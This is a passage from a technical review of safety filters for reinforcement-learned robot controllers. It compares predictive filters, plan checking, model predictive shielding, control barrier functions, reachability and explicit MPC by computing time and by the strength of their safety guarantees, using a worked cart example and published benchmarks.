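Both versions also soften some limits with a steep penalty, so the solver returns an action even when no plan satisfies every limit. When the filter corrected a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the 2023 experiments, it greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The low computing time therefore comes without the full guarantee that Wabersich and Zeilinger proved.

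### The drifting car

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the curvature for a drifting car to follow and estimates the road's friction. The filter corrects the curvature to keep the car within the track bounds over a plan of 10 points. On a laptop, the filtered policy was 3.6 times faster than an MPC planner on average and 4.1 times faster on the slowest decisions. The filter therefore used up at most 28% of the computing time saved by replacing the planner with the policy on average, and at most 24.5% on the slowest decisions.

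These figures cover only the choice of curvature and friction. Every variant also used a second MPC controller to turn that choice into steering and drive force. This controller took 48 milliseconds on average and has to run every 50. The policy acts every 100 milliseconds, so the controller runs twice per decision. If one processor does all the work in turn, the controller takes up 96 of those 100 milliseconds. If the MPC planner takes 36 milliseconds and the filtered policy takes 10, replacing the planner with the policy reduces the total from 132 to 106 milliseconds. That is a reduction of only about a fifth, and the total is still over the 100-millisecond limit.

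Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could omit the filter after enough training when time is critical. This would remove the only check on the policy's proposals before they reach the controller. The filter has no terminal safe set, so it can't fully guarantee safety, but it rejects a curvature if it can't find a way to stay on the track for the next 10 points. The policy is also less accurate on unfamiliar roads. On three new tracks, the filtered car's typical distance from the path was two to three times that on the training track.

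In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted space. Some policies trained with a predictive filter and received a penalty for every correction. After training, no policy violated a limit with the filter on. All of them did without it, although higher penalties made the violations rarer. Training with a filter can therefore reduce how often it has to intervene, but the filter is still needed after training.

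### The choice of planner

The share given back also depends on which planner the researchers choose for comparison. Viljoen, Shaw Cortez and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Predictive Control for Robotics*, compared a filtered policy for a simulated quadrotor with two planners. Both looked two seconds ahead, one in 2,000 equal steps and the other in 30 steps of increasing length. For a flight of five seconds, the computing times were:

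| Controller | Total computing time (s) |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 11.3 |
| Policy with filter | 31.7 |
| Planner, 30 steps | 329.6 |
| Planner, 2,000 steps | 40,697.0 |

The filter offset 6.4% of the savings relative to the 30-step planner and only 0.05% relative to the 2,000-step planner. The lower figure mostly reflects how slow the 2,000-step planner is, so the fastest planner that can do the task is the fairer comparison.

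The slowdown was a factor of 2.8, far below the factor of 40 for the flexible arm. It was smaller partly because the filter only ran when the drone left a region that the training data suggested was safe, and partly because the times include simulating the drone. This overhead makes the slowdown look smaller, but it doesn't affect the share given back, which is calculated from differences between times. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found something similar in training. Their filter made each training step five times slower in a light simulator, but in a heavier one, with a smaller filter problem, steps without a filter were only 13% faster.

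A filter can take too long to solve for a machine that acts quickly. Viljoen and colleagues' drone acts every millisecond, but the filtered policy and the simulation together took 6.3 milliseconds per step. They also state that their filter does not guarantee safety, because it uses only an approximation of the safe region.

### Deadlines

Engineers cannot know in advance which planning problems will be slow, so they have to reserve enough time for the slowest one at every step.

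On the flexible arm, the filtered network was 3.3 times faster than the planner on average, but only 1.9 times faster when each took its longest. The filter used up 30% of the time the network saved on average, and 53% in the slowest case. The filter's slowest solve also took longer than the 20-step planner's, although the filter was faster on average. This is probably because most proposals need little correction, while a few require the solver to find a very different plan.

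With the drifting car, the filtered policy gained slightly more on the slowest decisions than on average. The average is therefore not always too favourable, but it can't replace the slowest time.

The deadline can also make the filter worthwhile despite its computation time. Mamedov and colleagues simulated the arm with a 10-millisecond time step, which set the deadline. The 50-step planner took longer than that on average, and the 40-step planner did on its slowest solves. The filtered network never took longer than 7.3 milliseconds, and it was the only controller in their comparison that met the deadline and could reach the smallest target within the limits.

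The filter's 20 steps cover 0.2 seconds. If the arm acted every 5 milliseconds instead of every 10, the filter would need 40 steps to look equally far ahead. Each solve would then take about twice as long and have to finish in half the time.

The slowest time measured in a test is also not necessarily the slowest possible. In *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026), a standard solver for a simpler type of filter took 0.66 milliseconds on average and 20 milliseconds at its slowest, about 30 times as long. A formula that replaced the solver was 38.7 times faster on average but only 5.3 times faster on the slowest step. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that even when the number of calculations is limited, engineers have to analyse the compiled program on the actual hardware before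 they can state its longest running time.

When a solve runs late, a machine with a predictive filter can follow the stored backup plan, so the engineer can reserve less time than the slowest solve needs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists such a fallback among the requirements for a safety filter, along with up-to-date state estimates. If slow solves are frequent, however, the machine spends much of its time carrying out old plans and makes little progress on its task. An MPC planner with a terminal safe set can use the rest of its last plan in the same way, so the fallback is no reason to prefer the filter to the planner.

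Solving less often reduces the average load but not the time for a single solve. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) describes a filter for a spacecraft that starts a computation only when its safety margin is shrinking. It solved 142 problems instead of 2,401. But each computation must start early enough to finish before the margin runs out, so the engineer must know an upper limit on the computing time.

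### Timings on physical hardware

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also used their predictive filter on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. It ran 25 times a second, which leaves 40 milliseconds per decision. In simulation, the filter planned the thrust of four rotors over 20 steps. On the real drone, it planned only the desired roll and pitch angles over 10 steps, using a linear model with six state variables, and an internal controller handled the rotors. This reduced the number of unknowns from 320 to 80. The flights show that such a filter can run on a real drone, but they give no solve times, so we don't know how much of the 40 milliseconds it needs.

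Recent timings for other kinds of filter are lower, but they come from powerful computers. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that a cruise-control policy and its filter together take a mean of 1.99 milliseconds per step, with the filter taking 1.59. The paper notes that these times are for the test computer, not a car's hardware. *CSF* (2026) describes a filter for programs that generate robot movements, which its developers also tried on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A complete call takes 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics processor (GPU).

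The *CSF* timings also show that the solver can account for a small part of the time a filter adds. With one movement generator, the filter raised the time to produce a four-second movement from 1.61 to 7.60 seconds. The optimization took 0.14 seconds of the increase, and most of the rest went into preparing reference movements for the filter. A fair measurement therefore covers the whole call, including setup.

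A GPU is fast because it does many calculations at once, but the elimination described above works through the plan one step at a time, so running a predictive filter on a GPU does not automatically speed it up. GPU solvers have to reorganize the elimination or solve several planning problems in parallel.

The processor inside a small robot is usually slower than a laptop or desktop computer. If it slows the planner, the policy and the filter equally, the filter still uses up the same share of the time saved by replacing the planner with the policy, and it still slows the policy by the same factor. But each decision takes longer, while the deadline stays the same. On a processor three times slower than the one in the test, the flexible arm's filtered network would need up to 22 milliseconds for a decision that is due within 10.

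## Checking a proposed plan instead of optimizing one

In a predictive safety filter, every solver iteration simulates the machine over the horizon at least once. If the policy supplies a complete plan, the filter can simulate that plan once and skip the optimization.

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, developed a filter of this kind. Their network imitates an MPC planner, but it outputs all N inputs of the plan instead of only the first. The filter keeps a backup plan in memory and repeats these steps:

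1. Measure the state and let the network propose a plan.
2. Simulate the plan. It is feasible if every input and state respects the limits and the last state lies in the terminal safe set.
3. Choose the proposed plan if it is feasible and costs no more than the backup plan. Otherwise, choose the backup plan.
4. Apply the first input of the chosen plan.
5. Remove that input, add the terminal controller's next input at the end, and store the result as the new backup plan.

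The filter still predicts the future at every decision, but it no longer searches over possible futures, because the network's training has replaced that search. The filter checks every plan before using it, so even an arbitrarily bad network doesn't make the machine unsafe. It only makes the machine follow its backup plan more often.

The first backup plan has to come from somewhere else. Hose and colleagues suggest starting the machine at rest, where a backup plan is easy to construct, or computing one offline for a known starting state. The network's own first plan also works if it passes the check. An engineer could also let the network steer unchecked until one of its plans passes, but the guarantee would begin only then.

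### Why feasibility is enough

If the model is exact and the terminal set is invariant, the new backup plan is feasible whenever the chosen plan was, for the same reason as in the predictive filter. The filter chooses only feasible plans, so if the first backup plan is feasible, the machine never violates a limit.

The comparison of costs in step 3 has a different purpose, which is to make sure that the machine also reaches its target. The cost of a plan is

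V = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N),

where the terminal cost V_f accounts for everything after the horizon. Let K(x_N) be the terminal controller's input at the end of the plan, and x_{N+1} the state it leads to. The new backup plan then costs

V − ℓ(x₀, u₀) + [ℓ(x_N, K(x_N)) + V_f(x_{N+1}) − V_f(x_N)].

The engineer has to choose V_f so that the terminal controller lowers it at each step by at least that step's cost. The bracket is then zero or negative, so the new backup plan's cost is lower than the old plan's by at least ℓ(x₀, u₀). The filter accepts a proposed plan only if its cost is no higher than the backup plan's, so the cost of the chosen plan falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken. The plan's cost can't fall below zero, so the step costs can't add up to more than the cost of the first plan. The cost per step must therefore approach zero,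 and the machine approaches its target.

This proof does not require the plan to be optimal, an idea that goes back to *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999). Earlier proofs that MPC brings a machine to its target usually assumed that a solver finds the exact global optimum of a nonconvex problem in limited time, which solvers often cannot do. Scokaert and colleagues established mild conditions under which MPC also brings the machine to its target with suboptimal plans. They were considering solvers that are interrupted before they finish, but the proof also holds for plans from a network.

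Real machines also deviate from their models. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright proved in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC* that suboptimal MPC tolerates sufficiently small disturbances and measurement errors. Their proof needs an additional continuity assumption when there are hard limits on the state.

### The cart again

In the earlier cart example, the wall is at p = 10 and the horizon is N = 4. At p = −1 and v = 3, the network proposes the plan (0, −1, −1, −1). The cart would pass through 2, 5 and 7 and stop at 8, so the plan is feasible. The cart applies the first input, 0, and moves to p = 2 with its speed unchanged. The new backup plan is (−1, −1, −1, 0), which takes the cart through 5 and 7 and again stops it at 8.

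Suppose the network proposes (0, −1, −1, −1) again. This time, the cart would pass through 5, 8 and 10 and stop at 11, a metre past the wall, so the filter rejects the plan and applies −1 from the backup plan. The filter would have accepted full braking, (−1, −1, −1, 0).

When the policy proposed acceleration in this state, the predictive filter returned −1/3, because it can search for the mildest sufficient braking. A filter that only checks a plan must accept or reject it as a whole. The plan (−0.3, −1, −1, −0.7) is almost identical to the one the predictive filter found, but it ends 10 centimetres past the wall, so the checking filter rejects it and brakes fully.

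A network would also rarely bring the cart to exactly zero speed at the end of a plan, so in practice the terminal set has to be large enough to absorb small errors. Hose and colleagues trained their network on plans from a planner with limits tighter than the real ones, so a plan with a small imitation error usually stays within the real limits.

For machines with linear dynamics, a proposed plan can also be accepted in part. *Input-to-state stabilization of feasible model predictive controllers for linear systems* describes a way to mix the proposed inputs with the shifted inputs from the previous step, in a proportion that is easy to compute. On the cart, two thirds of the rejected plan (0, −1, −1, −1) and one third of the backup plan (−1, −1, −1, 0) give (−1/3, −1, −1, −2/3), the same plan that the predictive filter produces. Mixing is less reliable when the limits are nonconvex. For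 example, if one plan passes a tree on the left and the other passes it on the right, an even mixture may hit the tree.

The cart's terminal set supports only the safety half of the proof. If the target is at p = 10, a cart at rest at p = 8 is safe, but the terminal controller leaves it there, so the cost per step never falls. An engineer who only needs safety can omit the cost comparison, since every feasible plan is safe to apply.

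### The cost of one simulation

Hose and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor with two state variables and a quadrotor with ten. On the reactor, the network took 0.001 milliseconds and the check 0.082. On the quadrotor, the network took 0.065 milliseconds and the check 0.146. Solving the planning problem took several thousand times longer than the network and check together.

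The check therefore uses up less than 0.02% of the time that the network saves, but it slows the reactor's network by a factor of 83 and the quadrotor's by a factor of 3. The planner in this comparison was unusually slow, partly because it did not reuse its previous plan as a starting point. But even a single solver iteration took 0.7 milliseconds on the reactor and 2.4 on the quadrotor, so if the planner needed only one, the check would use up 12% of the time saved on the reactor and 6% on the quadrotor.

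Without the check, 15.2% of the quadrotor's simulated flights and 0.1% of the reactor's runs violated a limit, but none did with it. In one example, the unchecked network flew the quadrotor into a wall, while the checked one switched to its backup plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

The quadrotor followed its backup plan in 8% of steps, mostly because the proposed plan violated a limit. The reactor did so in 49% of steps, almost always because the proposed plan scored worse on the control objective than the backup plan. Nearly all of these rejected plans were safe. Near the target, both plans have objective values close to zero, so a tiny imitation error is enough to get the proposed plan rejected.

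For the quadrotor, Hose and colleagues solved 9.6 million planning problems, which took about 4,100 processor-core hours, and then trained the network for 37 hours. Even so, the network proposed a feasible plan from random starting states only 72% of the time.

### Safe Seq-AMPC

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Safe Seq-AMPC, that reduced both the training effort and the number of rejected plans. It uses a recurrent network that generates the inputs one at a time, taking the predicted state into account for each. The network learns by simulating its own plans with the known dynamics instead of imitating a planner. Training lowers the plans' cost and penalizes both constraint violations and plans with a higher cost than the shifted previous plan.

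Training each network took at most 1.7 hours on a graphics processor. It used 130,000 sampled starting states, although Clement and colleagues still ran a planner to discard those from which it found no feasible plan. On a robot arm, networks that imitated the planner's solutions from the same starting states never reached the target without the filter. The arm was at rest in all these states, so these networks had no examples of plans that begin while the arm is moving.

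To reject fewer safe plans, the filter allows a proposed plan to cost slightly more than the backup plan. The allowance after each step is

ε = min(ε̄, η · ℓ),

where ℓ is the cost of the step just taken and ε̄ is a fixed upper limit. Clement and colleagues set η to 0.9. The cost of the chosen plan then still falls by at least a tenth of ℓ at every step, which is enough for the machine to approach its target. This raised the share of accepted plans from 36% to 98% for a simulated vehicle and from 4% to 97% for the arm.

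Clement and colleagues compared the method with NMPC on four simulated tasks, testing three trained networks per task for 3,000 episodes each. The table gives the mean time per decision and the extra cost relative to NMPC. "Backup only" means the machine doesn't use the network; it follows its first plan to the end and then uses the terminal controller. For the last two columns, they deliberately gave the machine a poor first plan and ran 300 episodes.

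| Task | Filtered network (ms) | NMPC (ms) | Extra cost, backup only | Extra cost, filtered network | Poor first plan, backup only | Poor first plan, filtered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 0.360 | 21.6 | 1.59% | 0.10% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 0.321 | 29.0 | 0.05% | 0.02% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle among obstacles | 0.456 | 12.2 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
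| Robot arm | 0.383 | 35.3 | 0.00% | 0.26% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

Each decision takes 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds, of which the network takes 0.16 to 0.24. The filter roughly doubles the policy's decision time but uses up only about 1% of the time saved relative to NMPC, or at most 2.5% for the vehicle. The slowdown would be larger relative to a network that outputs a single action, because this network's time includes generating 10 or 20 inputs.

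The check's computing time is also much more predictable than a solver's, since the check simulates the same number of steps every time. On the arm, the standard deviation of computing time was 0.012 milliseconds for the filtered network and 270 milliseconds for NMPC. The check also stays fast over long horizons. In a separate test on the arm, extending the horizon from 5 to 60 steps raised the filtered network's time from 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds and NMPC's from 5.7 to 39 milliseconds.

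The networks violated a limit in 0.6 to 7.0% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. This result is little evidence of how the filter would perform on real machines, because the simulated machine followed exactly the model that the filter used. In that case, the proof already rules out violations if the terminal set is valid. For the quadrotor and the chain of masses, Clement and colleagues tested the terminal set only on many sampled states, so the guarantee for these two tasks depends on the set also being valid between those samples.

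The low cost in the main test is also weak evidence that the network plans well, because there was little left for it to improve. Each episode began with a feasible plan from an NMPC solver, and simply following that plan led to no violations and raised the cost by at most 1.59% compared with planning again at every step. On the arm, the network made the result slightly worse.

The runs with a poor first plan are more informative. Clement and colleagues had the solver compute this plan with a penalty on inputs that was 100 times too large, so the plan was feasible but sluggish. Following it gave a control cost 11 to 71% higher than NMPC's. The network reduced the excess to less than 1% on three tasks and to 5.3% on the arm, where results varied widely between episodes. The network can therefore much improve a bad plan in a small fraction of a solver's computing time. These runs also began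 with a solver's plan, so they don't show how often the network could find the first feasible plan itself.

### Simulating a fixed backup policy

Most trained policies output only one action, so they provide no plan to check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) handles this by adding a separate backup policy. The method simulates the learned policy's action for one step, then simulates the backup policy from the resulting state for up to N steps. If the backup policy safely reaches an invariant set in simulation, the machine applies the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's action.

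For the cart, the backup policy can be to brake as hard as necessary to stop. At p = 2 and v = 3, the method rejects any action above −1/3, because braking from the next state would no longer stop the cart in time. The cart therefore brakes fully if the policy proposes 0, but applies a proposed action of −1/3 unchanged.

Bastani proved that the machine stays safe forever if it starts in the invariant set and its dynamics are known and deterministic. The argument resembles the one for a stored plan. The machine enters only states from which the backup policy can recover, so the backup policy is always available at the next step. The method needs no solver, and its computing time grows in proportion to N. If the simulation takes too long, the machine can stop it and safely use the backup policy.

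The backup policy consists of a recovery policy that brings the machine close to a safe resting state and a simple controller that keeps it there. For a walking robot, the recovery policy slows the robot to a standstill, and the controller then keeps it upright. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Only the resting controller and its invariant set need a proof in advance, because the simulation tests the recovery policy at every step. Bastani's method for unstable resting states, such as a balanced pole, assumes that the dynamics are polynomial. For other machines it uses a polynomial approximation, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

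Relying on a single backup policy makes the method conservative. If the policy can only brake, the method blocks every action after which the machine would have to swerve, even if swerving would be safe. A network that proposes complete plans can include the swerve. The guarantee also depends on deterministic dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics (2019)* extends the method to random disturbances and notes that safety generally cannot be guaranteed in this setting.

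### Many backup policies in parallel

A robot in a hospital corridor may need more than one way to avoid a collision. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that meets stretchers as wide as the corridor. If it stops, they hit it, and it can't keep retreating because they move at 3 metres per second and it can move at no more than 2.85. It has to enter a side room and wait.

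Their filter holds a library of policies, including stopping, turning in various directions and entering nearby rooms. At every step, it does the following:

- It simulates each policy over a fixed horizon and records the smallest safety margin along the way, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
- For each policy with a positive margin, it works out which inputs would not reduce that margin too quickly.
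- It selects the policy that leaves the widest range of such inputs, and applies the input from this range that is closest to the one the robot's normal controller proposed.

The last step is a small quadratic program whose only unknowns are the components of the current input, of which a quadrotor has four. The simulations of different policies are independent, so they can run in parallel. In a warehouse test with a simulated quadrotor, increasing the library from 6 to 66 policies raised the mean time per step only from 13.5 to 23.4 milliseconds. Eight of 100 flights with the small library ended in a collision or at a step with no permitted input, compared with none with the large library.

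For an ordinary policy, a positive margin shows only that following the policy would keep the robot within the limits until the horizon, a few seconds ahead, given the current model and the obstacles the robot knows about. The robot may still reach a state in which no policy in the library is safe. The filter then applies the policy with the largest margin, with no guarantee of safety. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only for the case where every policy in the library is a certified backup policy with a terminal invariant set, the simulated margins meet additional mathematical conditions, and neither the dynamics nor the limits change.

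In the corridor, the robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 trials with the large library of backup policies, but in only 4 with model predictive shielding, which used a single policy for retreating. This does not contradict Bastani's proof, because Kim and colleagues checked the backup policies under the initial conditions and then introduced obstacles and other changes that made them invalid. The library helped less in another quadrotor simulation, where it succeeded in all 100 trials and a related filter with a single policy succeeded in 99.

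How the filter chose between policies mattered more than the size of its library would suggest. A variant with the same library chose whichever policy required the smallest immediate correction. It succeeded in only one corridor trial, probably because it let the robot continue until it had no time left to escape.

Kim and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor among 10 and then 12 simulated moving obstacles. The filter took about 32 milliseconds per step on the drone's own computer, less than the 50 milliseconds available at 20 commands per second.

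### Searching only when a plan fails

When a proposed plan fails the check, a filter can search for a new one instead of using a stored backup. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot. A planner proposes where the robot should place its feet, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning turns these footholds into joint commands 50 times a second. The filter simulates the robot's next five steps with a detailed physics model. If it predicts no collision, it passes the footholds on unchanged.

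If the filter predicts a collision, an optimizer simulates hundreds of random variations of the footholds in parallel and moves the plan towards the better ones, repeating this for several rounds. With the usual settings of three rounds and five steps, the filter planned three times a second on a powerful graphics processor. The policy keeps running during the search, so a slow search doesn't stop the robot.

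This saves computing time while the proposed footholds are safe, but the hardest decisions still require a full search. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that the method offers no guarantee. The optimizer penalizes collisions heavily and may settle on a poor plan, and it has no backup plan with a terminal safe set. In simulation, the filter greatly reduced contact with obstacles, but the robot still touched one in about 30 time steps per episode. Most of these contacts happened while a leg was swinging or when the policy took an extra step, rather than because a planned foothold was unsafe.

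Searching longer did not solve the problem, because the robot had already walked on by the time the new footholds were ready. With one version of the optimizer, increasing the number of rounds from three to six raised the search time from 220 to 570 milliseconds and the number of time steps with contact from 34 to 51.

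## Computing the safety guarantee in advance

The filters described so far all predict the machine's future while it runs. The best argument against planning at run time is that an engineer could work out the safe actions for every state before switching the machine on. This is possible as long as the model and the limits stay the same, because whether an action is safe then depends only on that action and the current state. A predictive filter instead does the calculation as the machine reaches each state, and repeats it whenever the machine returns to the same state.

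For the cart, the whole function fits on one line. The cart's braking distance from speed w is

D(w) = w + (w − 1) + (w − 2) + …

where the sum includes only the positive terms. An input u is safe exactly when the cart can still stop before the wall one second later:

p + v + D(v + u) ≤ 10.

At p = 2 and v = 3, five metres remain after the first second, so D(3 + u) can be at most 5. For speeds between 2 and 3, D(w) has three terms and equals 3w − 3. This gives 3 + u ≤ 8/3, or u ≤ −1/3. The predictive filter computed the same bound by planning four steps ahead. If the wall is at 9 instead of 10, D(3 + u) can be at most 4 and the bound becomes u ≤ −2/3.

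The formula still accounts for future motion, because D is a sum over all the seconds of braking that follow. But the engineer computes this sum only once, for all speeds.

The formula is easy to find because the cart has two state variables and one obvious way to avoid the wall. Most machines have more state variables and more ways to avoid a hazard, so engineers need a general method. These methods differ in how much they compute in advance, how much they compute at run time and how many safe actions they block.

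### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the largest possible safe set. It starts from a margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V(x) of a state as the smallest margin the machine will have from that state on if it acts as well as possible. A state is safe if V(x) ≥ 0.

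In discrete time, a program can compute V backwards. It starts with V₀(x) = ℓ(x) and repeats

V_{k+1}(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u V_k(f(x, u)) }

until the values stop changing. For the cart, ℓ is 10 − p. At p = 2 and v = 3, V₀ is 8, the current distance to the wall. The next three rounds give 5, 3 and 2, after which the value stays at 2, because a cart that brakes fully passes through 5 and 7 and stops at 8. In general, V is 10 − p − D(v), so the program arrives at the engineer's formula by itself.

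At run time, the filter only looks up the value of the state the proposed action leads to. The guarantee is deterministic if the model and the computed V are both exact.

The program usually stores V on a grid, and the size of the grid limits the method. With 100 points per dimension and four bytes per point, a machine with two state variables needs 10⁴ points, or 40 kilobytes. A machine with ten needs 10²⁰ points, or 400 million terabytes. Using 10 points per dimension reduces the larger grid to 40 gigabytes, but a ten-metre track would then have about one point per metre. The engineer would have to add a wide safety margin to cover the error between points, so the filter would block many safe actions.

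### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) avoids the grid by describing a safe set with a formula. The engineer looks for a function b(x) that is at least zero inside the set and negative outside, and the filter then prevents b from falling too quickly. A common form of the condition is

b(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · b(x),

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. The filter returns the permitted input closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies this condition. This problem has far fewer unknowns than a predictive filter's, because it covers a single step. Schoellig and colleagues point out that it can still be nonconvex in discrete time. In continuous time, it is a quadratic program if the input enters the dynamics linearly.

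With b = 10 − p − D(v), b is 2 when the cart is at p = 2 and v = 3. If γ is 1, b may fall to zero in one step and the filter returns −1/3, the same as before. If γ is 1/2, b must stay at 1 or above and the filter returns −2/3. As γ approaches 0, b can hardly fall and the filter brakes almost fully. Dallas and colleagues describe the same weakness in plain HJ reachability, whose controllers do not let the value decrease. One remedy is to correct the policy only near the edge of the safe set. Another is a control barrier value function, which combines the HJ value with an allowance like γ.

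The difficult part is finding a valid b. Every state in the set must have at least one permitted input that satisfies the condition. The simple choice b = 10 − p fails because the input does not affect the cart's next position, only later ones. At p = 8 and v = 3, the current position is safe, but the next one is 11 whatever the filter does.

Even a function that is nearly right can be invalid. Suppose an engineer replaces D(w) with w(w + 1)/2, which is smooth and agrees with D at every whole speed. Between whole speeds, it underestimates the braking distance by up to 12.5 centimetres. For a cart at p = 9.6 with a speed of 0.5, the formula gives a stopping position of 9.975, but one second later the cart is at 10.1, past the wall.

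Adding 12.5 centimetres to the formula turns it into (w + ½)²/2, which is never smaller than D. The corresponding b is valid, because full braking always keeps the cart in the set. The smooth formula makes the filter only slightly more conservative here. At p = 2 and v = 3, with γ = 1, the filter returns −0.338 instead of −0.333, and a cart at rest has to stay at least 12.5 centimetres from the wall.

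This check can rarely be done by hand for larger machines. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) mentions expert knowledge and optimization methods such as semidefinite programming as ways of finding b. These scale better than HJ reachability, but may find a smaller safe set. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), constructing a valid function for a nonlinear machine with limited inputs is still an open problem. With an invalid function, the filter can reach a state in which no permitted input satisfies the condition. Constraints can also conflict even if each has its own valid function.

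If the guaranteed set is too small, a filter can enlarge it at run time. A backup CBF simulates a backup controller and adds every state from which that controller safely reaches the original set. Predictive filters also use run-time computation to obtain a larger safe set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) extends the backup CBF by letting the simulation end in a region that is larger than the original set and grows while the machine runs. The resulting safe set contains the one an ordinary backup CBF would certify with the same horizon, so the filter blocks fewer actions without simulating further ahead.

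### Explicit MPC and feasible sets

Instead of computing a safe set, an engineer can compute the planner's answers in advance. This is the idea behind explicit MPC. The cart again shows how it works. Solving the cart's safety condition for u gives one upper limit for each whole number n = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

u ≤ (10 − p − v)/n + (n − 1)/2 − v.

n is the number of terms in the braking distance. At p = 2 and v = 3, the first four limits are 2, 0, −1/3 and −1/4. The filter returns the smallest value among all the limits and the policy's proposal, so if the policy proposes +1, the filter returns −1/3. For a cart that never exceeds 20 metres per second, the filter needs only 20 limits.

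For a linear model with linear limits and a quadratic objective, a program can automatically derive formulas for the best first input. In states where the optimal plan reaches the same limits, this input is given by the same linear function of the state, plus a constant. The program therefore divides the states into regions, each with its own formula. At run time, the controller finds the region that contains the current state and evaluates its formula. The guarantee is deterministic because the result is the exact solution of the planning problem.

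The number of regions can be very large. In the quadrotor's 20-step plan, each of the 320 unknowns can be at its lower limit, its upper limit or neither, which allows about 10¹⁵² combinations. Most never occur, but the number that do tends to grow quickly with the horizon and the number of limits. A filter also needs a finer division than a planner, because its output depends on the proposed input as well as the state.

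A neural network can store the regions more compactly. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The smaller of two numbers a and c is a − max(0, a − c), so a single unit can apply one of the cart's limits exactly, and a chain of 20 units can apply them all. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2020) proved that ReLU networks can exactly represent the MPC solution for any linear machine of this kind, and gave bounds on the number of layers and units required. Deep networks suit this task because they can represent exponentially more regions than networks with one hidden layer.

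The result shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. A trained network normally only approximates the solution, so it has no guarantee unless someone verifies the finished network. The result also doesn't extend to nonlinear machines, whose MPC solutions generally don't consist of linear pieces.

A less demanding option is to store only the feasible set, which contains the states from which a plan exists, and leave the choice of action to the policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) combine such a set, computed offline, with deep reinforcement learning to enforce hard limits during training, when a mistake could irreversibly damage the machine. Such a method offers a deterministic guarantee if the model is exact and the set is control invariant. For a large or nonlinear machine,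 the set is as difficult to compute and store as the other safe sets above.

### Learning the safety function

Neural networks need no grid, so researchers also use them to approximate safety functions. Didier and Zeilinger start from a predictive control barrier function. Its value is the smallest weighted total of limit violations among all plans from the current state, so it is zero if some plan satisfies every limit and positive otherwise. In the original method, a solver computes this value at every step and then solves a second planning problem to find the action. Didier and Zeilinger instead compute the value offline for many states and train a network to approximate it.

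At run time, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and evaluates the network there. If the result is zero or less, the machine applies the action. Otherwise, the filter calculates how much the network's value could decrease in one step. It then searches the actions that achieve a chosen share of that decrease for the one closest to the proposed action. Both calculations cover only one step, so a longer planning horizon doesn't slow them down.

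Didier and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated miniature race car with five state variables and nine round obstacles. The plans behind the training data covered 50 steps of 20 milliseconds. The average computing times per decision were:

| Operation | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Network accepts the proposed action | 0.26 |
| Filter corrects the action with the network | 37 |
| Original method with two planning problems | 500 |

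The network is therefore about 1,900 times faster than the original method when it accepts an action, but only 13 times faster when the filter must correct one. An average correction also takes almost twice as long as the car's 20-millisecond time step, so it would arrive late on a real car with the same computer. The faster decisions required computing about 12 million training points in advance, which took 20 hours on 48 processor cores. The validation data took another 16 hours on the same cores, and training the network took 2.2 hours.

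The network can also make the filter more conservative. The original function is zero throughout the safe set, so a small positive error makes a safe state look dangerous. To show this, Didier and Zeilinger trained networks that were deliberately too small for a pendulum with two state variables. Over 10,000 random states, the filter's total correction inside the safe set was 9.3 times that of the original method. They then redefined the function so that it is negative inside the set and decreases with distance from the edge. This lowered the ratio to 3.5, and to 1.35 when the filter required only a fifth of the possible decrease at each step.

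Didier and Zeilinger's theorem guarantees that the machine reaches the neighbourhood of the safe set and stays there if the network's largest error is small enough. The guarantee is deterministic, but the neighbourhood may include states that violate a limit. For the race car, they measured the average error on validation data, not the largest error across all states. The evidence that this filter keeps the car safe is therefore empirical and consists of five simulated runs of 70 steps, in which the car always avoided the obstacles.

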